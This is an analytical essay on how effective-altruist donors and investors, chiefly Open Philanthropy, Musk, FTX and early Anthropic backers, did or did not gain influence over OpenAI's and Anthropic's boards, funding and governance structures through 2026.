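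Open Philanthropy also wrote on the grant page that it would later ask whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading groups, and how far the two organisations agreed about risk. It planned an informal review each year and a fuller one at the end of the three years, before any renewal. By 2025 it had added no results to the page. Tax returns show that OpenAI's nonprofit received only $2.7 million in contributions in 2020 and almost nothing in 2021, which rules out a renewal on the same scale.

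### The people who knew one another

Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei when Open Philanthropy made the grant. Her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher, and Paul Christiano, another researcher there, both advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this at the bottom of the grant page.

This was a conflict of interest. Karnofsky ran an organisation that had a duty to spend Moskovitz and Tuna's money well, and it was giving that money to the employer of his housemates, one of whom was about to become his brother-in-law. Open Philanthropy made the problem a little worse by explaining that its view of which AI groups mattered most rested largely on its technical advisers' opinions. It also consulted its advisers before making the grant. It did not say which ones, but if Amodei and Christiano were among them,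 it was relying on OpenAI's employees to judge OpenAI's importance.

Open Philanthropy disclosed the conflict of interest, so readers could discount its decision accordingly. It did not describe any further safeguard, such as Karnofsky leaving the decision to colleagues, and he took the board seat himself. In its defence, very few people in 2017 both understood the most advanced AI research and worried about catastrophe, and many of those who did worked at one of two or three laboratories. Open Philanthropy listed its staff's informal relationships with OpenAI's staff as an advantage because they would make it easier to talk. Whoever the advisers were, they were right that OpenAI would become one of the most important AI developers. The conflict is a good reason to scrutinise the grant, but it doesn't show that a disinterested donor would have turned OpenAI down.

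### How much of OpenAI's money it was

OpenAI's tax returns don't name its donors, so the shares below assume that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each of the three years, as planned.

| Year | Contributions to the nonprofit | Its spending | $10 million as a share of contributions | $10 million as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | no payment yet | no payment yet |
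| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 30% | 35% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 20% | 19% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | 30% | not comparable |

The 2019 spending figure isn't comparable because most of OpenAI's staff moved that year to a new company, described below. When Open Philanthropy made its offer, $10 million was nearly as much as OpenAI had spent in all of 2016. The full $30 million was between a fifth and a quarter of all contributions over the nonprofit's first six years. OpenAI (2024) puts Musk's donations at less than $45 million and everyone else's at more than $90 million, so Open Philanthropy gave at most a third of what donors other than Musk gave.

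The grant mattered most in 2018. OpenAI's nonprofit ended that year with net assets of $2.2 million. Without the $20 million due from Open Philanthropy by then, it would have been almost $18 million short, about four months of spending at that year's rate. OpenAI would have had to find other donors, cut its plans or bring in investors sooner.

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 30 times the grant and about seven times everything the nonprofit received from donors in its first six years. By 2023 Microsoft had put in $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. A threat to withhold $10 million might have worried OpenAI in 2017, but it would hardly have mattered after Microsoft invested.

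### Musk's failed attempt to take control

Musk gave OpenAI more than Open Philanthropy did and asked for much more in return. His lawyers put his donations at $38 million, about 29% of the nonprofit's contributions through 2021. By the summer of 2017, he and the other founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and spent the next weeks negotiating who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the shares.

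Musk also wanted to hold most of the investors' shares and to have investors appoint four of the first seven directors. He told the others that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that his influence would fall to about 25% as the board grew to as many as 16 members. He gave a similar account in court in 2026, testifying that new shareholders would have diluted his stake, according to PBS.

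Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, didn't trust Musk to give up control. On 20 September 2017 they wrote to him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. According to OpenAI, the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, the car maker he runs, and left the board in February 2018 after the others declined.

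Both sides in the lawsuit chose which messages to publish, so each document may favor the side that released it. Still, nobody disputes that Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, withdrew his money during a fight over control and did not get control. OpenAI quickly found a replacement in Hoffman, who joined the board in March 2018 and a year later helped lead the first investment in OpenAI's new company. A donor who had given less than Musk and held one ordinary board seat could hardly have forced OpenAI to change course by threatening to leave.

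Musk came to see OpenAI's commercial success as a betrayal of the people who had funded it. In October 2022 he called it "a bait and switch" in a message to Altman and claimed to have provided nearly all of OpenAI's earliest funding. He later sued, and his lawyers argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI broke by turning to profit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes OpenAI's lawyer pressing him in court on whether he had backed away from his own funding promises. In May 2026 the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so it never reached the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether a donor could have held OpenAI to its original form.

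### Karnofsky and the 2017 plan for a company

The only mention of Karnofsky in the emails about these negotiations is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy tried to use its money to change a decision. On 22 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent Musk a summary of a talk with Altman. She wrote that, according to Altman, "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and had possibly offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, without firmly committing to it. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million.

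If the account is right, a director and donor offered OpenAI money to keep its legal form. Open Philanthropy would have been using its wealth openly and in support of OpenAI's stated mission, which is hard to call undue influence. But the account reached Musk third-hand, and Altman had just lost his biggest funder, which gave him a reason to suggest that others would pay.

The offer also doesn't seem to have decided anything. Brockman and Sutskever had already told Zilis that they wanted to stay with the nonprofit, because the negotiations with Musk had collapsed two days before. The $100 million never arrived. From 2018 to 2021 the nonprofit received about $86 million from all its donors, including the rest of Open Philanthropy's original grant.

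### The charter and the new company

In April 2018, about a year after Karnofsky joined the board, OpenAI published a charter that closely matched Open Philanthropy's own views. OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also promised that if another project with similar values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project.

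Karnofsky was well placed to influence the document. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, compiled from tax filings and archived web pages, shows that the board had four members after Musk left in February 2018: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky, the only one who had not co-founded OpenAI. Hoffman joined in March, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, joined in April. One director in four or five could have done much to shape a short document, but no published draft shows who wrote which line.

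OpenAI had reached Open Philanthropy's view on at least one issue before the grant. Open Philanthropy disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for sharing AI as widely as possible, because some discoveries might be dangerous to publish. OpenAI's charter said it expected to publish less for this reason, but Sutskever had written as early as January 2016, 14 months before Karnofsky had a vote on the board, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He was replying to an email in which the sender had pointed OpenAI's founders to "Should AI Be Open?", a Slate Star Codex essay that Open Philanthropy later linked to on its grant page.

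The charter did not settle how OpenAI would pay for its research. In January 2018 its leaders considered raising money through an "initial coin offering", a sale of digital tokens to the public. Altman told Musk that several members of the safety team were worried about it, and Musk refused to support it. OpenAI had dropped the idea by March. Altman then worked on a plan to let companies and wealthy individuals invest for a limited profit.

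In March 2019 OpenAI announced the result, a company called OpenAI LP. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any return above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first legal duty was to the charter. Open Philanthropy stood to receive no financial return because its $30 million was a donation, but if it had invested that money on first-round terms, it could have received up to $3 billion.

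The new company created another conflict of interest on the board, because Hoffman was now both a director of the nonprofit and an investor in the business it was supposed to supervise. OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes in the company, and barred those who did from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A draft of the announcement in *OpenAI Email Archives* lists eight directors, so at most three of them could hold stakes. Under these rules, it was useful to have a director who represented a donor with no shares. Karnofsky may still have had an indirect financial interest, however, because Daniela Amodei worked at OpenAI before leaving for Anthropic, and OpenAI's employees could receive stakes in the company.

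Karnofsky reportedly disliked the 2017 plan to create a for-profit, yet he was on the board when OpenAI created one in 2019. OpenAI has not published how he voted. He may have been outvoted or changed his mind, but he could also have opposed the first plan and supported the second without contradicting himself. The 2017 plan would have given Musk initial control, while the 2019 plan left the nonprofit in charge and limited investors' returns.

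None of this was regulatory capture, since no public agency was involved. The 2019 voting rule was meant to prevent a private equivalent, in which investors win over the board that oversees them. The issue came up again in the 2023 board crisis.

### Safety research at OpenAI

OpenAI employed well-known safety researchers while Karnofsky was a director, but the two most important, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were there before he arrived. The grant page already lists both as OpenAI researchers. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and contributed to a method that developers later used to build chatbots, in which AI is trained on people's judgements of its answers.

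By early 2019 OpenAI had organised its roughly 100 staff into capabilities, safety and policy. This fits both what Karnofsky had planned to argue for and what the founders had been telling one another. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should put "increasing effort into the safety/control problem", instead of the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. Separating Karnofsky's effect from the founders' own intentions would require hiring plans or budgets from before and after his arrival, and OpenAI has released neither.

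### Karnofsky leaves and Toner joins

Karnofsky resigned from the board in autumn 2021. He cited a potential conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Resigning was a normal way to handle such a conflict, but it left Open Philanthropy without a direct voice at OpenAI. OpenAI appears to have made no announcement, and Loeber inferred the date from changes to its website.

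In September 2021 OpenAI (2021) announced the appointment of Helen Toner to its board. Toner, a director at a Georgetown University research centre, had once worked for Open Philanthropy and would play a large part in the events of November 2023. Loeber suspects that Karnofsky chose her as his successor, which is plausible given their history and the timing, but is an inference.

Loeber also thought the seat looked permanent. One of his readers objected that the deal had covered only three years, in which case Karnofsky could have recommended a successor but could not have imposed one. Open Philanthropy did not state on the grant page how long Karnofsky would serve or who would replace him. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky described the seat as Open Philanthropy's "for a few years". If so, he spent his last year or more as a director with no payments left to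 strengthen his position.

By 2021, donors had no financial leverage over OpenAI, and its nonprofit reported only $3,066 in contributions that year. The board still legally controlled a business funded by Microsoft, so a seat mattered far more than it had in 2017, but Open Philanthropy had not secured a lasting right to one. Some AI safety writers think the mistake was failing to secure that right, rather than making the grant.

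### What Karnofsky and Moskovitz have claimed for it

Karnofsky told Patel that he defended the grant mainly because of the board seat, which let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. He did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones. He conceded that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. His assessment calls for caution because he was judging his own decision, though he was also praising the main competitor of his wife's company.

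Someone on an effective altruist forum asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its influence. In the main reply, Moskovitz wrote that he was unsure how much anyone could legally share, and that it was hard in general to establish how much difference a director had made. At a high level, he wrote, Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Another participant recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them.

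Getting a subject onto the agenda is a form of influence, and directors have good reasons to keep board discussions private. But neither Moskovitz nor Karnofsky has named a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without Karnofsky, nor have the critics who accuse Open Philanthropy of controlling OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's first test in 2017 was whether the partnership had produced concrete differences, and outsiders still can't tell whether it did.

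### The argument that OpenAI got the better deal

Some people who share Open Philanthropy's fears about AI think the grant made the danger worse. They argue that OpenAI needed credibility with the small community worried about AI risk, and that a large grant from that community's biggest funder supplied it. In their view, talented people who might have refused to work at OpenAI took jobs there, and others who might have condemned it as reckless kept quiet because they believed someone they trusted was inside OpenAI. In return for the grant, Open Philanthropy got one vote on OpenAI's board, which it lost four years later.

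One of Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the partnership was to raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk by associating it with a leading laboratory. The partnership could also have given OpenAI legitimacy. A young researcher in 2018 could find a respectable, well-paid job in AI safety at OpenAI, and OpenAI could use that researcher's presence as evidence that it was a responsible place to build AI.

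Critics also complain that the money sped AI up, but Moskovitz disagrees. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He is plainly right about this, since OpenAI had already been running for more than a year when the grant was made. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner and created its for-profit company earlier, or other early donors would have given more. He hoped Open Philanthropy had slowed things down slightly. The nonprofit's thin reserves at the end of 2018 support his point about timing.

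His questioner replied that extra money pays for extra attempts at a breakthrough and supposed, for illustration, that each attempt cost OpenAI $1 million and had a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. Under those assumptions, $100 million gives a 63% chance of at least one success and $130 million gives 73%, so a $30 million grant adds about ten percentage points. If OpenAI already has $1 billion from other sources, success is almost certain and the grant adds practically nothing.

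The disagreement is therefore mostly about how easily OpenAI could have replaced the money. Moskovitz had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, and had seen investors fund it because of a good story and modest progress. He thought OpenAI could have raised another $30 million in the same way, if necessary at a lower valuation. Hoffman's quick rescue in 2017 suggests that Moskovitz was right, though it does not prove that OpenAI could always have found another rich acquaintance to help.

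The argument about legitimacy applies even if the money made no difference. One defender of the grant accepted that effective altruists working at OpenAI had probably brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though this range was a guess. He thought they had a much larger effect than the $30 million, and added that most of them had not gone to work there because of the grant. Amodei and Christiano, for example, had joined before it. He still considered the grant worthwhile because it had made OpenAI easier to influence.

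Another defender pointed to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote a fifth of its computing power to alignment research. Critics answered that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, which would be a small part of what it had a few years later. The promise's connection to the grant is also weak, because Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board almost two years earlier.

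A hiring record would be better evidence than any of these estimates. The critics would have a strong case if safety-minded researchers had turned down OpenAI before March 2017 and accepted offers afterwards, citing Open Philanthropy's support. Nobody has published such a record, so the claim about legitimacy is reasonable but unproven.

Christiano took more care over the problem when he returned to OpenAI in September 2026, this time as a director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Open Philanthropy had been much warmer in 2017, when it described OpenAI's leaders as apparently "highly value-aligned with us", though it expected some future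 disagreements.

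## 2021 to 2023: early investors in Anthropic and what their money controlled

By the time Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in autumn 2021, his wife and several of his friends had started Anthropic, a rival laboratory. Because Anthropic was founded as a company, effective altruists who wanted to back it bought shares instead of making grants. Investors linked to the movement supplied most of Anthropic's money through 2022, and an Open Philanthropy employee sat on its board. But FTX, the largest of these investors, held shares without voting rights, and by early 2024 Amazon and Google had committed about nine times as much as all the early backers combined.

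### From grants to shares

Anthropic's founders formed a Delaware public benefit corporation rather than a nonprofit, the structure OpenAI had started with and outgrown by 2019. Its directors may balance shareholders' returns against the company's stated purpose, which is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

A public benefit corporation lets its directors consider the public's interests but gives the public no way to make them do so. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. An investor in Anthropic could therefore gain more power than a donor to OpenAI had, but only if the shares carried votes, and start-ups often sell shares without them.

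Most of Anthropic's early backers got a claim on its profits but no board seat, whereas Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board for its $30 million and no claim on profits.

### The 2021 round and the FTX round

In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, a start-up's first large sale of shares. Jaan Tallinn led the round. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. The nonprofit is now called Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor paid. Lead investors often ask for a board seat, but Anthropic mentioned none in its announcement. Tallinn's published biographies describe him as a board observer, which means he could attend meetings but not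 vote.

Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried. The other investors included Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, head of engineering at his exchange, FTX. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, but Anthropic did not list Moskovitz. FTX paid $500 million, which was 86% of the round and 71% of the $704 million Anthropic had raised so far. Anthropic had about 40 employees, roughly as many as OpenAI had when Open Philanthropy made its grant, but it had raised more than 20 times the amount of that grant.

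Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment gave FTX only non-voting shares in Anthropic, CNBC reported in 2024. Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board. Amodei had an obvious reason to distance himself from a convicted fraudster, but FTX's non-voting shares support his account.

David Strom is therefore right that Bankman-Fried was Anthropic's financial godfather, at least in 2022. Bankman-Fried also had some informal leverage for about seven months, because Anthropic was going to need far more money to train larger models and he looked like the person most likely to provide it until FTX collapsed that November. Strom and other critics have not identified anything Anthropic did to please him.

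FTX's investment probably affected Anthropic's speed more than its decisions. Without FTX, Anthropic would have raised $204 million in the two rounds. It had no product to sell, and venture investors were becoming more cautious in 2022. But Google invested around the end of that year, so Anthropic could perhaps have replaced FTX's money several months later, on terms that suited a large technology company. If so, Bankman-Fried's investment sped Anthropic up by several months and gave him no say in how it used that time.

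### The sale of the FTX stake

After FTX filed for bankruptcy, John Ray, a specialist in winding up failed companies, took charge of its assets, with a duty to recover as much as possible for its creditors. He had no votes at Anthropic and no reason to care how it trained its models unless that affected the share price. The estate explored selling its Anthropic shares in 2023 but put the sale on hold in June. Anthropic's value rose sharply over the following months, so the estate gained by waiting.

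In March 2024 the estate sold nearly 30 million shares for $884 million. Its court filings show that an arm of Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, bought close to $500 million worth and that the trading firm Jane Street bought about $100 million worth. By early June the estate had sold its last 15 million shares for $452 million, with the venture firm G Squared as the largest buyer. The two sales raised $1.34 billion, about 2.7 times what FTX had paid. Most of the biggest EA-linked stake in an AI developer went to a Gulf state and a group of financial firms.

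Anthropic seems to have had more influence over the sale of FTX's shares than FTX ever had over Anthropic. CNBC reported that Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. According to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, Mike Kubzansky, the head of Omidyar Network, the eBay founder's philanthropic investment firm, had asked someone at Anthropic whether the company wanted an investor who cared about its mission. He was too late for the funding round then under way, but he soon got a call about the FTX shares.

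Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought just under 250,000 of the shares for $7.5 million but received no special rights. They hoped to talk regularly with the company, and their main request was that workers should have a say when employers introduce AI. Kubzansky said they were "under no illusions" about their influence. A couple of other foundations dropped out because they doubted they would have an impact, and asked why a company with so much money needed theirs. These are not EA foundations, but an EA donor buying a small stake in 2024 would have been in the same position.

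### How quickly the early money stopped mattering

The table below gives two measures of Anthropic's dependence on EA-linked investors. One counts only FTX, and the other counts every investor in the first two rounds. The latter is too broad because it includes Schmidt and others with no clear tie to the movement.

| Date | Total raised so far | FTX's share | Share from the first two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
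| May 2021 | $124 million | none | 100% |
| April 2022 | $704 million | 71% | 100% |
| About the end of 2022, with Google's first investment | $1.0 billion | 50% | 70% |
| Early 2024, after Amazon and Google's larger investments | $8.3 billion | 6% | 8% |
| October 2026, before the stock market listing | $141 billion | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The end-of-2022 row includes about $300 million from Google, which the Financial Times reported in February 2023. The early 2024 row adds the $7.3 billion that ImpactAlpha says Anthropic raised over the previous year. That sum includes commitments that investors had not yet fully paid. The October 2026 total comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the listing documents by a blogger who follows AI safety. The calculation leaves out any shares that Tallinn or other early backers bought later.

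Early investors pay a low price for their shares, so their share of a company can exceed their share of the money it has raised. FTX supplied about 6% of Anthropic's funds and still owned just under 8% of the company in early 2024. Dependence, though, has more to do with money than ownership, because a company has reason to please the people who may fund it next. From 2023 onwards, those people worked mostly for technology companies and ordinary investment firms. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the money Anthropic kept from its November 2026 listing and a simultaneous private sale at about $117 billion, more than 160 times what it raised in its first two rounds.

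### Who got a seat on the board

In May 2023 Anthropic raised its next round, the Series C, and created a board seat for investors. Only investors in that round or later rounds could vote for this director, so Tallinn, Moskovitz and the FTX estate could not use their earlier shares to vote for the seat. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, the venture firm that led the round, took the seat.

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic's charter also once required certain decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, to be approved by either the investors' director or 61% of the board. An ordinary venture investor had thus negotiated a stronger formal right than any the EA-linked backers are known to have held.

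Someone from the movement sat on Anthropic's early board. Vox reported in 2023 that the company's four directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Razavi and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Muehlhauser had one vote in four, the same share Karnofsky had briefly held at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was not among the investors Anthropic named, although its main funder, Moskovitz, was. Anthropic did not mention Muehlhauser's seat when it announced either of its first two funding rounds, so there is no public evidence that anyone obtained the seat by investing.

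His position also created a conflict of interest. Directors are supposed to supervise a company's executives, and the husband of one Anthropic executive had co-founded and helped to run Muehlhauser's employer. That connection could have made him too lenient with Anthropic as easily as it could have given Open Philanthropy power over the company. He left the board in 2024 to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, and by then another body had begun to choose directors.

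### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's founders wanted some directors to answer to people who would not profit from the company. In 2021 they wrote an early version of this arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the Series A investment documents. The committee was due to elect its first director in 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic turned it into the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

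Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other Series A investors therefore bought their shares under an arrangement that would eventually give outsiders power over the board. Conventional venture investors might have refused such terms in a first round, so this is the most likely way EA-linked money had a lasting effect on Anthropic. The case for this isn't strong, because Anthropic describes the Trust as its own design, and Amazon, Google and many other investors later accepted it.

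The Trust's power comes from Class T shares, which Anthropic created when the Series C closed. These shares pay nothing and have no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of those directors rises over time and as Anthropic raises more money, and Anthropic promised that it would reach a majority of the board within four years.

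Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain major steps. Loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model as an example. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trustees can block important decisions. But according to Anthropic's own 2023 account, the trustees had a right to notice and would have to act through the directors they elect.

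The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect their own successors. They must legally ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances shareholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

### From effective altruists to a former central banker

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that took a year. All five had connections to effective altruism:

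- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had been a managing director of GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell had recommended to donors.
- Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, which housed several of the movement's main organisations, and had worked at Open Philanthropy.
- Jason Matheny ran the RAND think tank. He had earlier founded the Georgetown centre where Helen Toner worked, with money from Open Philanthropy.
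- Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy, had founded the Alignment Research Center.

Muehlhauser was a director when Anthropic announced these names, so the movement had people both on the board that chose the trustees and among the trustees. People had reasonable grounds in 2023 to suspect that effective altruists were arranging to control Anthropic. Trustees choose their successors, so a group that wanted to keep the Trust within the movement could have kept electing its friends, and anyone with this suspicion would have expected that.

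The trustees did not do this. By October 2026, only Shah remained of the original five, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The other trustees were then Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Fontaine's think tank has received grants from Open Philanthropy, but he made his career in foreign policy. Mowshowitz complains that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and would like it to concentrate on catastrophic risk.

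The trustees' choice of directors supports the same conclusion. They have appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Loops infers that they also chose Chris Liddell, an official in Trump's first White House. None of the four came from an EA organisation.

The Trust's possible closeness to Anthropic is a better reason for concern. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Supervisors who hope to be hired by the company they oversee have a reason to go easy on it, which is a familiar cause of capture in public agencies. The prospect of a job may never have influenced Cuéllar, but a ban on hiring recent trustees would remove the temptation.

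Vacancies can also weaken the Trust. Kreps resigned from the board in May 2026, and five months later the trustees had not replaced him. They were entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but the board had only three of theirs and three elected by shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have defeated the Trust's directors with the support of his sister and Razavi.

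### What the listing documents reveal

Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement in 2023, but said that most changes to it would need the consent of the trustees plus either the board or the other stockholders. The agreement also included "failsafe" clauses, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the Trust's power did. Anthropic argued that the design was new and might contain mistakes, which the company should be able to correct. But outsiders could not tell how large a majority would be needed or which stockholders could form one.

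The agreement became public in October 2026, when Anthropic filed the documents for its listing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists it among the 33 exhibits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the five classes of share on which voting power depends after the listing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls | Claim on the company's value |
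|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | No vote, except where the law requires one | Yes |

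The Trust fills most of the board and the founders can decide who fills the rest, so an outside investor can't elect anyone against their combined wishes. An investor with 5% of the Class A shares would have about 2.5% of the general vote. If a majority of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow the Class A result (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). This is one of the few cases in which a large outside shareholder could affect the outcome.

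Two charitable shareholders also gave up their votes. Among the exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies under which Dario Amodei votes their shares. These shareholders handed formal power to the developer's chief executive, the reverse of what most critics of EA donors describe.

Mowshowitz concludes from the documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If the founders disliked the directors the trustees chose, they would need the support of their employees, but not of Moskovitz, Tallinn or any other early backer. The Trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. Its influence depends on choosing good directors and giving advice that people follow.

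Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A hostile shareholder would then need more than one annual election to replace the directors whom shareholders elect.

None of this guarantees that Anthropic will put its public purpose first. Legal and policy experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in how it measures public benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when that benefit "becomes costly".

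### Staff, founders and a shared way of thinking

Employees can influence a company, as can its investors and voting shareholders. Scribner notes that Time found deep EA ties among Anthropic's funders and early staff, and The New York Times reported in 2023 that many of its early hires were effective altruists. In a company of 40 people, a dozen colleagues with the same outlook can shape what everyone else treats as common sense, even without instructions from a donor.

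Anthropic's founders have distanced themselves from the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. Her denial is hard to interpret because effective altruism has no membership list and the FTX fraud had made the name a liability by then. Her brother's Giving What We Can pledge and the founders' later promises to give away most of their wealth are better evidence of what they believe, but do not show that anyone tells them how to run Anthropic.

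The most detailed academic account of this shared outlook is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a qualitative study by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024). They examined four areas where people in AI safety meet, recruit and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", whose members share moral convictions and ideas about what counts as good evidence.

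Ahmed and colleagues found that recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might read a forum post about dangerous AI, get career advice from an organisation that shares the concern, and then write research that persuades the next student. Members also take jobs at technology companies, universities and policy groups, which keeps their ideas in public debates about AI. Open Philanthropy has funded important parts of this system, including the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and an essay contest on AI risk.

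The study explains how donors could influence a company they don't control, but it does not measure how much they did, because Ahmed and colleagues had no similar community that developed without the donors for comparison. People may also have joined because they found the arguments convincing, and the existence of a shared culture doesn't show whether its beliefs are correct.

A close-knit field needs outsiders to check its work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. The sample was tiny, and only one person coded it. Navaie did not compare papers with and without EA funding, so the lack of outside checks may be a weakness of the whole field rather than something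 donors caused.

### Donor influence or a common cause

Anthropic's early investors and its founders both feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic. That fear could have led the investors to buy shares and the founders to act cautiously, even if the money had no effect on how the founders acted. To show that investors influenced Anthropic, a critic needs evidence that their shared beliefs can't explain.

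The founders held these beliefs before they had the investors' money. Anthropic's 2021 announcement lists "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that Dario Amodei and Christiano helped to write, among its team's earlier work. Both men were advising Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI, so at that stage Amodei, who later headed Anthropic, may have influenced the donors more than they influenced him.

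Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot is a harder test of investor influence. The company trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022, at about the time FTX invested, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude commercially in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A critic could argue that EA-linked investors had restrained the company and then lost their influence over it.

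The dates don't fit that explanation well. When Anthropic launched Claude, as much as 70% of the money it had raised came from the first two rounds, and Amazon's large investments and most of Google's were months away. FTX had collapsed, but it had never had a vote that could stop a release. Competition from ChatGPT explains the change more simply. The founders' own caution could explain the earlier delay, and neither explanation requires an instruction from an investor.

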